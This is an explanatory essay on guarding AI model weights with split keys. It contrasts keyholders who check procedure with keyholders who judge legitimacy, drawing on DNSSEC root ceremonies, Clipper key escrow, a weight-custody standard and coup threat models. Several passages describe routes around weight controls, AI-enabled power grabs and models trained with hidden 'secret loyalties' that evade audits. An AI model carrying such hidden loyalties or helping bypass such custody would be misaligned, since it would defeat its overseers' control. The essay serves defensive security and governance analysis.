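# Rubber-stamp and judgment-exercising keyholders for AI model weights

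## Model weights, shared custody and the two kinds of keyholder

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly compact design and many billions of weights, which encode nearly all of its abilities. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can use the model.

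A developer can guard a model's weights by encrypting them and dividing the power to decrypt among several keyholders, people or organizations who must consent before anyone can decrypt, copy or move the weights. The keyholders' role can be to confirm that a request followed the agreed procedure, which critics call a rubber stamp, or to judge whether the request is legitimate and refuse it if it is not.

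### What a full copy gives its holder

Most people use a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, through a website or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can log what users ask, block some answers and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy running elsewhere. The AI developer Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it concentrated on protecting weights because a thief could run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring, for as long as a dangerous project took.

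Some safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic (2026) describes its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that their weights are identical and that Fable 5 ships with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Someone who copies the weights does not get the classifiers. The copy does include any refusals trained into the model, but Anthropic acknowledges that further training can probably remove them without much trouble. The holder of a helpful-only model, which a developer trains to follow instructions without the usual refusals of harmful requests, does not need to do that training.

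Copying a model is also cheap compared with building one. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight security, cited training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs makes weights worth stealing. The developer also cannot recall a copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model that was among the best of its day leaked irreversibly.

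The size of frontier model weights gives some protection against theft. They fill several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that stealing them would take long enough for someone to notice. Without such a limit, size helps little, because two terabytes can pass through a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

### How a threshold works

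Shared custody usually follows a k-of-n rule, under which any k of the n keyholders can release the weights together. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, for example, any three can release the weights, but two cannot.

A standard way to build this is Shamir secret sharing. Let the decryption key be a number s. The system picks two more numbers, a and b, at random and forms the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx². Each keyholder receives one point on the curve. With s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1, the five shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so the first three keyholders can recover the key:

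s = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7

The first two alone know only that s = f(3) − 15, and f(3) could be anything. (Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps two shares from narrowing down the key at all.)

When k of n keyholders must consent, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block a request. Under a 3-of-5 rule that is three, so two keyholders who are certain that a request is wrong cannot stop it if the other three consent. Raising the threshold to four lets two refusals block a request, and raising it to five gives every keyholder a veto. Failing to respond has the same effect as refusing, whether or not the keyholder intended it, so at a threshold of five, one lost key or unreachable keyholder also blocks every request.

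The threshold controls only the decryption step. Once three keyholders have pooled their shares, whoever assembled the key can keep it, unless the system lets each keyholder contribute to the decryption without handing over a share. No version of the scheme controls what happens to the weights once they are decrypted. A model that serves the public also has to be in usable form on its servers all day, and an engineer who can copy it from there can bypass the keyholders and use the weights without their consent.

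### Ordinary reasons for asking

Requests to move or open the weights are part of running an AI company. For example, a company that opens a new data centre has to place a copy there. RAND listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models (including fine-tuning, which is further training for a special purpose), the company's internal use, public access through an interface, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently.

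A single company can have copies of its model weights in many places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its main commercial models as running through three outside cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. One critic argued from this, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that the weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Similarly, requiring keyholders' consent protects a hosted copy only if the host cannot access it without them.

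Even the more alarming requests can be innocent, so a keyholder could not treat "government", "fewer refusals" or "helpful-only" as proof of bad intent. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for national security work, refuse less often when a request bears on that work. They run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for users with security clearances, and as of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how those users used them. Evaluators also want to know what a model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which models reached real computer systems while their cyber safeguards were deliberately turned off for testing. Anthropic has also used a helpful-only model to play a misaligned AI, to see whether its monitoring would catch one. These uses do not necessarily require sending a copy of the weights anywhere,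 since a developer can switch safeguards off on its own servers.

### What developers do now

Under the two-party control Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An account from April 2026 specifies that the second person must also be an employee, so the approver comes from inside the company.

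This threshold is low because the requester needs only one approval. If any of ten colleagues may give it, all ten would have to refuse for the request to fail. Anthropic withheld part of its description of the control, so it is unclear whether requesters can choose their approver. In its 2025 account, Anthropic calls the second person's part "peer review" but sets no standard for weighing the justification, so an approver could honestly read the job as either rubber-stamping or exercising judgment. Anthropic claims only that the control makes the compromise of a single user account less likely to expose the weights.

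That modesty fits the threats the company set out to meet. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the scope of its security standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. This definition covers anyone in a position to use the two-party procedure, and would cover a chief executive with the right to request access, so Anthropic does not claim that its standard would stop them.

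RAND's security scale for model weights runs from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Approval by several parties first appears at SL3, the level at which RAND expects a system to withstand insiders as well as criminal syndicates. It is only one of the measures at that level, which also include cutting the number of people who have access and making them work through software that resists copying.

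The position had changed little by August 2026. ai.rud.is reports that two-party approval was still among ten listed controls and that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. It also reports that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which. Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer, itself included, yet met the standard of stopping such insiders and the most capable state attackers. Nothing in Anthropic's account of its own controls suggests that anyone outside the company holds a key, and it is unclear whether any other developer has given one to an outsider.

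Anthropic recommends controls that reach the top of a company once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it says a developer of such AI should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use the models to cause catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already welcomed the idea in the February 2026 version. The restrictions are meant to stop people from getting round an internal policy on how staff may use the models, and a company might achieve this through monitoring, without keyholders. They are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

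### Splitting the weights among countries

A more ambitious scheme gives the keys to governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights. Decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of the members (a 6-of-9 threshold), so any four could block it. The United States could not decrypt the weights or block decryption on its own.

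The split key is meant to guard against American defection, such as a seizure of the data centres once the project has succeeded. Half of those data centres would be in the United States, and a split key would not protect weights already decrypted and running there. Forethought would also give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres, which would partly address this problem. It describes the note as work in progress and proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". The proposal differs in kind from a company's two-party control because its keyholders are there to restrain the most powerful participant.

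### Two kinds of keyholder

A procedural keyholder checks only that the request followed the agreed procedure: the right people signed, the request file (the documents and technical evidence given to the keyholder) is complete, and the destination is on the approved list. This keyholder can still refuse a request, and should if a signature is missing or forged. Software could do much of this checking.

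A judging keyholder also decides whether the request is legitimate. A legitimate request comes from someone with the authority to make it, serves a permitted and truthfully stated purpose, and is limited to what that purpose needs. Unlike a procedural keyholder, a judging keyholder may refuse a request that is formally in order but still wrong.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between two outside reviews of its safety work. In one, held roughly once a year, reviewers check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, but don't assess "substantive outcomes". In the other, they assess whether the reasoning in its risk reports is sound. Unlike a keyholder, who can hold up an urgent transfer by refusing, these reviewers can only publish comments, and they often have weeks to write them.

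Suppose a developer's model weights can be unlocked only by any three of five keyholders acting together. On a Friday evening, the chief executive asks for a full copy of the helpful-only version of the company's strongest model to be sent to a new server cluster by morning. The stated reason is an urgent government contract. All the required signatures are in order.

The contract may well be real, since governments do buy models that refuse less, new clusters need copies, and customers have emergencies. The chief executive may also have invented or exaggerated the story to obtain a copy that nobody monitors, whether for private gain or to help a small group take power. The request would carry the same signatures in either case. If at least three of the five keyholders are procedural and can be reached, the copy leaves that night. To stop it, three keyholders have to refuse, by morning, a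 request in which every formality is correct.

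## What a keyholder who checks procedure does

A procedural keyholder works through a closed list of questions, each with a yes-or-no answer that the request file can settle. For a request to move model weights, the list might be:

1. Identity: is the requester the person named in the file?
2. Authority on paper: do the rules let someone in that post make this request, and have the required people signed it?
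3. Quorum: are enough keyholders taking part?
4. Form: is every document present and complete?
5. Destination: is the receiving system on the approved list?
6. Time window: do the request and the transfer fall within the permitted dates and hours?

The keyholder must consent if every answer on the list is yes and refuse if any answer is no. Nothing off the list counts, so a keyholder with a bad feeling about a request that passes must still consent, and one who knows that an emergency is real must still refuse if a signature is missing. Two careful keyholders with the same file will therefore always give the same answer.

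### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns internet names into the numeric addresses of machines. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check that nobody has tampered with an entry. Each signing key is itself signed by a higher key, in a chain that ends at a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates the root key. Every quarter, the affiliate uses it to sign the working keys that Verisign, the company that maintains the top of the directory, will use the following quarter.

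The signing takes place at ceremonies in two guarded facilities, in Virginia and California. The root key is kept in a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network. IANA, the part of ICANN that keeps the internet's central registries, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before the device will work (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). Five officers (7 − 3 + 1) would therefore have to be absent or unwilling to hold up a signing.

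The officers must be outsiders who are not directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen of them, seven for each facility, from thirteen countries including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Another seven representatives hold shares of a backup key, and five of them must take part to restore the root key from backup. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), no contract binds any of these people to perform their duties.

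An officer holds a metal key to a safe deposit box. Opening the box also requires a guard key, which the ceremony's administrator carries, and the box sits in a safe whose combination another staff member knows. The box contains a smartcard that the officer provides to help activate the device. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes, so the PIN provides no secrecy. An officer consents by bringing the key and staying while the device is active.

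The ceremony follows a script. Staff switch the device on, load Verisign's request, check it, sign it, export the result and switch the device off. Software confirms that the request carries a valid signature from Verisign's current key and follows on from the previous request. Alternatively, a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read out the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. The officers' checks are simpler. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a serving officer describes confirming that tamper-evident bags are intact and that seals and serial numbers match, without ever handling the root key.

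An officer can object to a broken seal, a wrong number or a skipped step. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks officers to give feedback during the ceremony and to attest to the wider community afterwards that it ran properly. But under the 2022 procedure, the administrator alone decides what to do about an unplanned event, after consulting a witness who is also on the staff. PCH, which also holds signing ceremonies, gave participants more say in its 2018 script. Anyone who noticed a problem was to interrupt at once, and the participants had to agree on a resolution before going on.

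Departures from the script are common. One crypto officer wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that the 57th ceremony was the first without exceptions in two years of service. Even a procedure that runs to dozens of pages needs someone who can use discretion, and in these ceremonies that person works for the operator.

The officers have little else to judge because the root key has essentially one permitted use, signing the root's own set of keys, whereas a request to copy model weights can have any number of purposes. A bad signature also does limited damage because no signature may stay valid for more than 21 days, while a copy of the weights does not expire.

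The officers have less power to block a signing than the threshold suggests. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers the case in which officers are unavailable and the current signatures are about to expire. Staff then film the event, drill open the deposit boxes if they have no physical keys, and sign anyway. The rule is meant for absence rather than protest, but an officer who stayed away in protest would look much like one who could not travel. The rule is sensible for the root key, because a missed signing could make signed names fail across the internet, but the same right to drill would let an AI developer bypass its keyholders.

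### The Clipper escrow agents

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but still let investigators decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into two 80-bit components, each useless for decryption without the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the holders of the components. This was a 2-of-2 threshold, so either holder could have blocked a release.

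The written rules gave them almost no grounds for doing so. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994), a federal agency with a criminal wiretap had to send each agent a certification containing seven items:

- the agency conducting the wiretap and the person certifying the request
- a statement that the agency had the necessary legal authorisation
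- the date on which that authorisation ended
- a docket number or similar reference to its source
- a statement that the calls used this kind of encryption
- the identification number of the chip
- the serial number of the device that would do the decrypting

Each agent "shall release" its component on receiving the certification. The items closely match the general list: identity, authority on paper, time window, form and destination (given by the serial number).

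The agents would have needed to see only a reference to a court order, not the order itself. The Attorney General announced that a lawyer on the investigation would always assure the agents that the wiretap was valid. But when the investigating agency had certified its own request, the lawyer's confirmation was due only "as soon thereafter as practicable", while the agents' duty to release the components began when they received the certification, so the components could have gone out before any lawyer had confirmed anything. The Justice Department would check afterwards that an authorisation existed. For state wiretaps, where a principal prosecutor had to submit the certification, the department could choose whether to check. If officials broke the procedures, the person they had wiretapped could not use the breach to have the evidence excluded.

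Splitting the key between two agents protected against one of them being corrupt or robbed. It did much less against a false certification, because both agents would have read the same statement and checked it against the same list. Adding more agents would not have helped. Similarly, requiring more procedural keyholders to approve a request involving model weights makes it harder to get a forged or incomplete request through, but not a well-formed request that contains a lie.

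### The Weight Custody Manifest

The closest thing to a procedural keyholder for model weights is software. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification that the company OPAQUE released as a developer preview. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on machines the customers control. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer".

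The developer and a custodian both sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the software allowed to serve them. Each approved version appears as a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software's state. The custodian runs a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key and releases it in four steps:

1. The customer's system asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
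2. The system's processor, and its AI chip if the manifest requires it, returns signed evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary transport key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, looks for revocations, makes sure the evidence is fresh and compares the measurement with the approved ones.
4. If everything matches, the broker seals the decryption key so that only that system can open it. If anything does not, it sends no key.

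Siddique tested this in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released a placeholder key to software with the approved measurement. When Siddique changed the measurement, the broker refused and reported that the new one was not on the accepted list. The reference software passed all 91 cases in the public test suite, which cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original.

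Those tests check the logic on synthetic evidence and skip cryptographic verification of the AI chips. OPAQUE also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 chip and AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anyone planning a deployment would still have to test their own machines.

Other limits would remain even if the hardware were perfect. An approved measurement shows that the expected software is running, but that software may still be unsafe. Siddique's article points out that if the approved program has a function for exporting weights, it still has that function after passing every check. The broker also cannot tell a genuine chip's signature from one an attacker makes with a key extracted from such a chip. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind. A system that has the key must keep renewing its permission and wipe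 the key if the permission lapses, but whether the key is wiped depends on how the customer builds the serving system.

The manifest protects a developer against its customers, so it offers little protection against the developer's own leadership. A chief executive who controls the developer's signing key can approve a new cluster by signing a new manifest. The custodian would also have to sign the manifest and set the broker to accept it. This might stop the chief executive if the custodian is independent, but probably nothing would if the custodian belongs to the same company.

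### Why anyone would want a rubber stamp

The best argument for procedural keyholders is that someone else has already judged the request. In the Clipper scheme, a court was supposed to have authorised the wiretap before any request reached the escrow agents. If the agents had weighed the case again, a records office could have overruled a judge. Banks rely on a similar division of labour when they pay against documents without investigating the underlying sale.

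Given that division, a closed list has advantages. A requester can read it and know in advance what the answer will be, and a requester who is refused knows which fault to correct. The keyholder needs little expertise. A Clipper agent had to recognise a complete certification, not assess the evidence against a suspect. The role also gives its holder little power, because someone who may refuse only for a listed fault has no legitimate way to hold out for money, a favour or a change in company policy.

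Audits are simpler too, because anyone with the list and the file can work out what the keyholder should have done. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script of the 12 August 2026 ceremony, footage from three audit cameras, the signing logs and the signing computer's operating system.

Checking a list is also quick, though gathering the people to do it may take time. The Justice Department chose its two agents partly because they could respond promptly, and a key broker can respond automatically at any hour. But an emergency root ceremony would take place about 48 to 72 hours after the announcement, because the officers have to travel.

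For model weights, the weak point in checking procedure is the assumption that someone independent has judged the request. That assumption may be false when a company's chief executive asks for a copy and subordinates countersign.

### Whether software could do the job

If the file answers every question on the list, a program can do the check faster than a person, who may get bored. Software already validates the requests at root ceremonies, and the Weight Custody Manifest needs no person at the moment of release. Using people also takes a lot of their time, and they are hard to assemble. Filip, a crypto officer, records a 2022 ceremony that took 14 people six hours. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, preparations to replace the root key in 2021 stalled because the representatives could not travel during the pandemic.

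A human witness can see things that a program receiving a file cannot detect, such as a cut in a bag or a stranger in the room. But people can also be fooled, and signers who relied on a screen have approved things other than what it displayed.

Independence matters more, because whoever administers the software can change its answer by changing the program or its list of approved destinations. At an AI company, that person reports, at least indirectly, to the chief executive. A software update cannot override an outsider who holds a metal key. The root-key operator can still bypass the officers by drilling the boxes open, but the bypass would be conspicuous because it damages the boxes, the operator's own rules require it to film the event, and the officers can ask why it happened.

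They can also tell others what they saw. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) gives two main reasons for holding ceremonies and lists transparent witnessing ahead of producing the signatures. This benefit would be smaller for model weights, because anyone can watch a scheduled root ceremony online, while a transfer under a government contract may be secret. A keyholder who can never mention the transfer adds only a private record. The officer who wrote for APNIC worries that both facilities are in the United States, where government action could keep the representatives out. Keyholders for an American company's weights could face the same problem.

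A human keyholder may also notice something odd that the checklist doesn't cover. Under a strictly procedural rule, the keyholder can report it but must still consent. A keyholder who is allowed to refuse because something looks wrong is exercising judgment, since no fixed set of facts determines whether something looks wrong.

BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* argues that an automated change can also be well governed if it has equivalent separation of roles, evidence and conditions for stopping. That seems right. A broker run by an outside custodian, with a log the developer cannot edit, would do most of what a human who checks procedure does, and would be available at any hour. A program on the developer's own servers would not provide the same check, so a human outsider is worth having in that case.

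### The Friday-evening request

The chief executive's request for the helpful-only model can now go through the six checks. The details below extend the example, and any well-run company could manage them.

| Check | What the keyholder finds | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chief executive signs with a registered security key and confirms by video call | Yes |
| Authority on paper | The rules let the chief executive order transfers, and the required colleagues have signed | Yes |
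| Quorum | Three of the five keyholders are online | Yes |
| Form | The file names the model version, the contract and the amount of data, with no blanks | Yes |
| Destination | The infrastructure team added the new cluster to the approved list that afternoon | Yes |
| Time window | The rules permit urgent transfers at any hour | Yes |

All six answers would be the same if the contract did not exist. The keyholder checks only that the contract number is there, as with the docket number in a Clipper certification. The destination passes because people who report to the chief executive put it on the list.

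A different list of rules could have stopped the transfer, for example by requiring three days' notice for any copy of a helpful-only model or barring such copies from clusters less than a month old. A procedural keyholder would apply those rules to the chief executive as readily as to an engineer. But the rules would also block a transfer needed in a real emergency, and they work only if someone thought of them before Friday and the chief executive cannot waive them. Without such a rule, all three keyholders have a duty to consent, and an auditor reviewing the file on Monday will find that they did their jobs correctly.

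## What it means to judge whether a request is legitimate

A judging keyholder who received the chief executive's file on Friday evening would run the same six checks, confirming from the file who is asking and that the paperwork is complete. The keyholder would then ask whether the contract exists, whether it calls for a full copy of the helpful-only model, and whether the colleagues who signed could have refused.

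### Five questions about a request

A keyholder can test whether a request is legitimate by asking five questions:

1. Authority: does the requester's power extend to this request?
2. Purpose: is the stated purpose true, and do the law and the company's rules permit it?
3. Scope: does the purpose need this much access, to this version of the model, for this long?
4. Safeguards: do the monitoring and other limits on use travel with the copy, and if not, does the purpose explain why?
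5. Honest procedure: did the people who approved the request know what they were approving, and did anyone change a rule or a list to let it through?

A chief executive has wide authority, but it may not cover a particular request, for example if the board has reserved decisions about helpful-only models for itself. The company also grants this authority for running the business, so moving weights for private ends arguably exceeds it even if no rule mentions the case.

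*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers grant access to their most advanced internal systems in tiers, based on need and possibly security clearance. The same reasoning applies to copies of a model. A customer who only needs the model's answers can get them through an interface, while one who has to run the model offline needs a copy, though rarely of the helpful-only version.

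Safeguards are part of a request's scope, because an unmonitored copy of the weights lets its holder do more than a monitored one. Honest procedure affects whether the request is properly authorized, since a signature means little if the signer feared being fired. Keyholders should ask about each separately, because a problem with either is easy to miss when the paperwork is complete.

A keyholder can answer all five questions without deciding whether the request is a good idea. If the company licenses its model at a loss, the keyholder may think the deal foolish, but the chief executive has the authority to make it. Similarly, when the company has a process for deciding safety questions, a keyholder who would have been more cautious than the safety team has no ground for refusing a deployment that the team reviewed and accepted, but does have grounds to refuse if someone skipped a required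 review. An engineer who wants to smuggle out a copy of the model because they believe the company's owners are reckless may be right, but still has no authority to take it.

### The argument for judgment

The case for giving keyholders this job has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The gravest misuse of a model's weights may come from people who are entitled to ask for them.
2. Those people write the procedure, or can set it in motion.
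3. So a correctly followed procedure cannot tell misuse from ordinary use, and someone has to judge the request itself.

Support for the idea that entitled people are the gravest threat comes mainly from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It considers how one person or a small group could seize a state with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. People staging a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could weaken that check:

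- Singular loyalty: an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader.
- Secret loyalty: someone trains AI systems to serve them covertly, and governments or armies later adopt those systems.
- Exclusive access: a few people have the use of much stronger AI than anyone else.

Exclusive access matters most for keyholders. Forethought expects developers to restrict access to their most powerful models, even among their own employees. But a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either. Forethought therefore considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat to the security of models without guardrails. It wants protection that is "robust to even the most senior insiders" and, among other measures,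 suggests requiring permission from several parties.

Such a person would need more than a copy of the weights. Forethought's scenarios involve enormous numbers of AI workers running at once, which requires data centres. The size of the destination cluster is therefore some evidence of what the requester could do with the copy.

Nobody can measure how likely any of this is. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Forethought's Tom Davidson, gives an estimate of 10% over the next 30 years. That figure covers all three routes, so the part of the risk that keyholders for weights could prevent must be smaller.

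### Whether leaders are the main threat

Leaders may not be the most likely attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how attackers could sabotage or subvert AI systems, notes that hostile intelligence services may recruit a company's staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes insider threats from employees and contractors, with motives ranging from personal grievances to espionage. Procedural keyholders are useful against many of these people because an outsider or a junior engineer usually has to forge something or exceed their permissions.

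But the premise is about how bad the misuse could be, and a less likely attacker can do more damage. *AI Integrity* also singles out executives for "particular scrutiny", because a sudden jump in AI capabilities could expose them to unprecedented temptation or pressure.

A more serious problem is that a company's leader may not need a copy of the weights. Someone who controls the training process could insert a secret loyalty before any keyholder receives a request. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with such loyalties, at three sizes. Auditors without access to the models' internals mostly missed the loyalties, although they did better once they knew whom the model served. Monitoring the training data reliably caught the planted samples, but keyholders who guard the finished weights are not positioned to do that monitoring.

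Misuse may also be too gradual to recognise in a single request. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) distinguishes consolidating power from staging a coup and considers consolidation probably more plausible. Someone consolidating power could make a series of requests that are each lawful and easy to defend. Forethought sees a similar difficulty in monitoring how people use models, since some misuse shades into legal activities such as lobbying and becomes apparent only over many sessions. A keyholder would need a record of past requests to have much chance of seeing the pattern.

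Guarding against leaders can also reduce safety. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover must be careful about how measures against human takeover affect the risk of AI takeover. Government-mandated audits of AI systems might reduce both risks, but other measures could make an AI takeover more likely. Keyholders, for example, could raise that risk by refusing safety researchers the helpful-only model they need to test a monitoring system.

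### Whether a better procedure would be enough

A board, a regulator or a contract, rather than the company's leaders, can set the procedure and deny the chief executive any power to amend it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but points out that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms on which it buys AI. Forethought also thinks that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts.

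It is harder to take away a leader's power to start the procedure. The requester chooses when to ask, describes the purpose and supplies much of the file, no matter who wrote the rules. This is enough for the argument to hold, because a false statement of purpose can satisfy rules that an honest board wrote.

A defender of procedural keyholders could reply that the rules should require better evidence. Besides three days' notice, the rules could require the customer to confirm the contract directly. Forethought suggests allowing access to models without guardrails only through interfaces that log their use, or not training such models at all. Any of these rules might stop the Friday request without anyone exercising judgment, so the claim that procedure can never separate misuse from legitimate use is too strong.

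A requester can read a fixed list of conditions and prepare for it, for example by waiting three days or finding a customer willing to confirm a sham contract. A keyholder who exercises judgment can ask a question the requester did not expect. But if that keyholder has only false documents to read and nobody to call, they will probably reach the same answer as one who only checks the list. The argument therefore supports judgment only for keyholders who have a source of information the requester does not control. Even these keyholders add a new danger, because they can use their veto for bad reasons.

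Anthropic wants its own models to exercise similar judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), in a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Someone who obtains a helpful-only model may not face this check, in which case the keyholders' decision about the copy matters more.

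### Harold Hering's question

A request is authentic if it really comes from the person it appears to come from and nobody has altered it. Codes and signatures can establish that, but not whether the request is legitimate. Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force lost his career after asking how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president.

In 1973 Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training in California to launch nuclear missiles. In an interview for Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he recalled being satisfied with the checks on launch crews. Two officers decoded each order separately and compared the results, and both had to turn their keys at the same time. But when a class discussed striking first, Hering realised that nobody had told the trainees what checks applied to the president. He asked the instructor, who told him to put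 the question in writing.

Hering wrote that he was unsure whether he might one day have to launch on an "invalid, unlawful order". He would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be placing blind faith in one man's judgment. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) sums up the problem as "Who authenticates the authenticator?"

The Air Force took Hering out of training about six days before graduation. Superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he did not need to know the answer. At a later hearing, a military judge offered to tear up the question and forget it. When Hering asked for a different post, the Air Force withheld his promotion, removed him from flying and revoked his security clearance. It forced him to retire after he had exhausted his appeals. He became a truck driver and later a counsellor. He told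 Slate he had thought his actions were proper "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again.

General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, gave a different account. According to a statement that Radiolab read to Hering, Dougherty had found that Hering repeatedly promised to turn his key but always added a condition, for example that he had to think the order was legal or morally necessary. Hering denied ever saying this and said he had only wanted to know that a check existed higher up.

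Dougherty was describing a judging keyholder, who would weigh the order before obeying it. Hering said he was willing to be a procedural keyholder as long as somebody else had judged the order first. Procedural keyholders make sense only under that condition, and the Air Force would not tell him whether it was met.

William Perry, a former US defence secretary, told Radiolab that only the president could order a nuclear launch and that nobody had the right to countermand the decision. Slate recounts a report that James Schlesinger, defence secretary under President Nixon, asked subordinates to check with him before carrying out any unusual presidential orders. That check would have been improvised and dependent on one worried official.

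The Air Force had reasons for not wanting crews to judge. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if an adversary doubts that the United States will respond. A president facing incoming missiles would also have only about six or seven minutes to decide. Neither reason applies well to model weights. An AI company's ability to copy its model quickly doesn't deter any adversary from attacking, and most transfers can wait for a few phone calls. A company also has less power over an outside keyholder than the Air Force had over a major.

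The comparison holds better for what a keyholder can know. Hering could not learn the president's reasons from a valid launch code, and a keyholder for model weights cannot learn a chief executive's reasons from a valid signature. Both decisions are also irreversible.

Nuclear custody provides little evidence that keyholders can restrain the person at the top, because its designers were mostly trying to protect the president's control against the military. Under President Truman, civilians kept the plutonium cores of atomic bombs in guarded vaults, and the guards' job was to shoot anyone who tried to take one without presidential authorisation. In 2017 Radiolab described a bill before Congress that would have required a declaration of war before a president could launch a first strike. Under the bill, legislators would have judged whether a first strike was justified, and the launch crews'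 job would have stayed the same.

### Three hard cases

Control of an AI company can quickly come into doubt, as OpenAI's 2023 board dispute showed. Suppose a board dismisses the chief executive, who calls the vote invalid and refuses to leave. Both sides then ask for a copy of the weights, and both can prove their identity. Since neither has settled authority, neither request is legitimate under the definition, and a keyholder should refuse both until a court or another agreed body decides who is in charge. Refusing both keeps the keyholder from choosing a leader, though it helps whichever side already controls the running servers. The dispute is no reason to delay a request that both sides approve, such as a routine backup.

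Forethought discusses a related problem for AI systems that must obey the law when authorities disagree about what is legal. The systems could follow a committee's interpretation, but deferring to it completely could let the committee stage a coup. Keyholders who defer to a single body on questions of authority take a similar risk, so they need some limit on what they will accept from it. For example, a court ruling on which directors hold office is easier to accept than a court order to send the weights to the judges.

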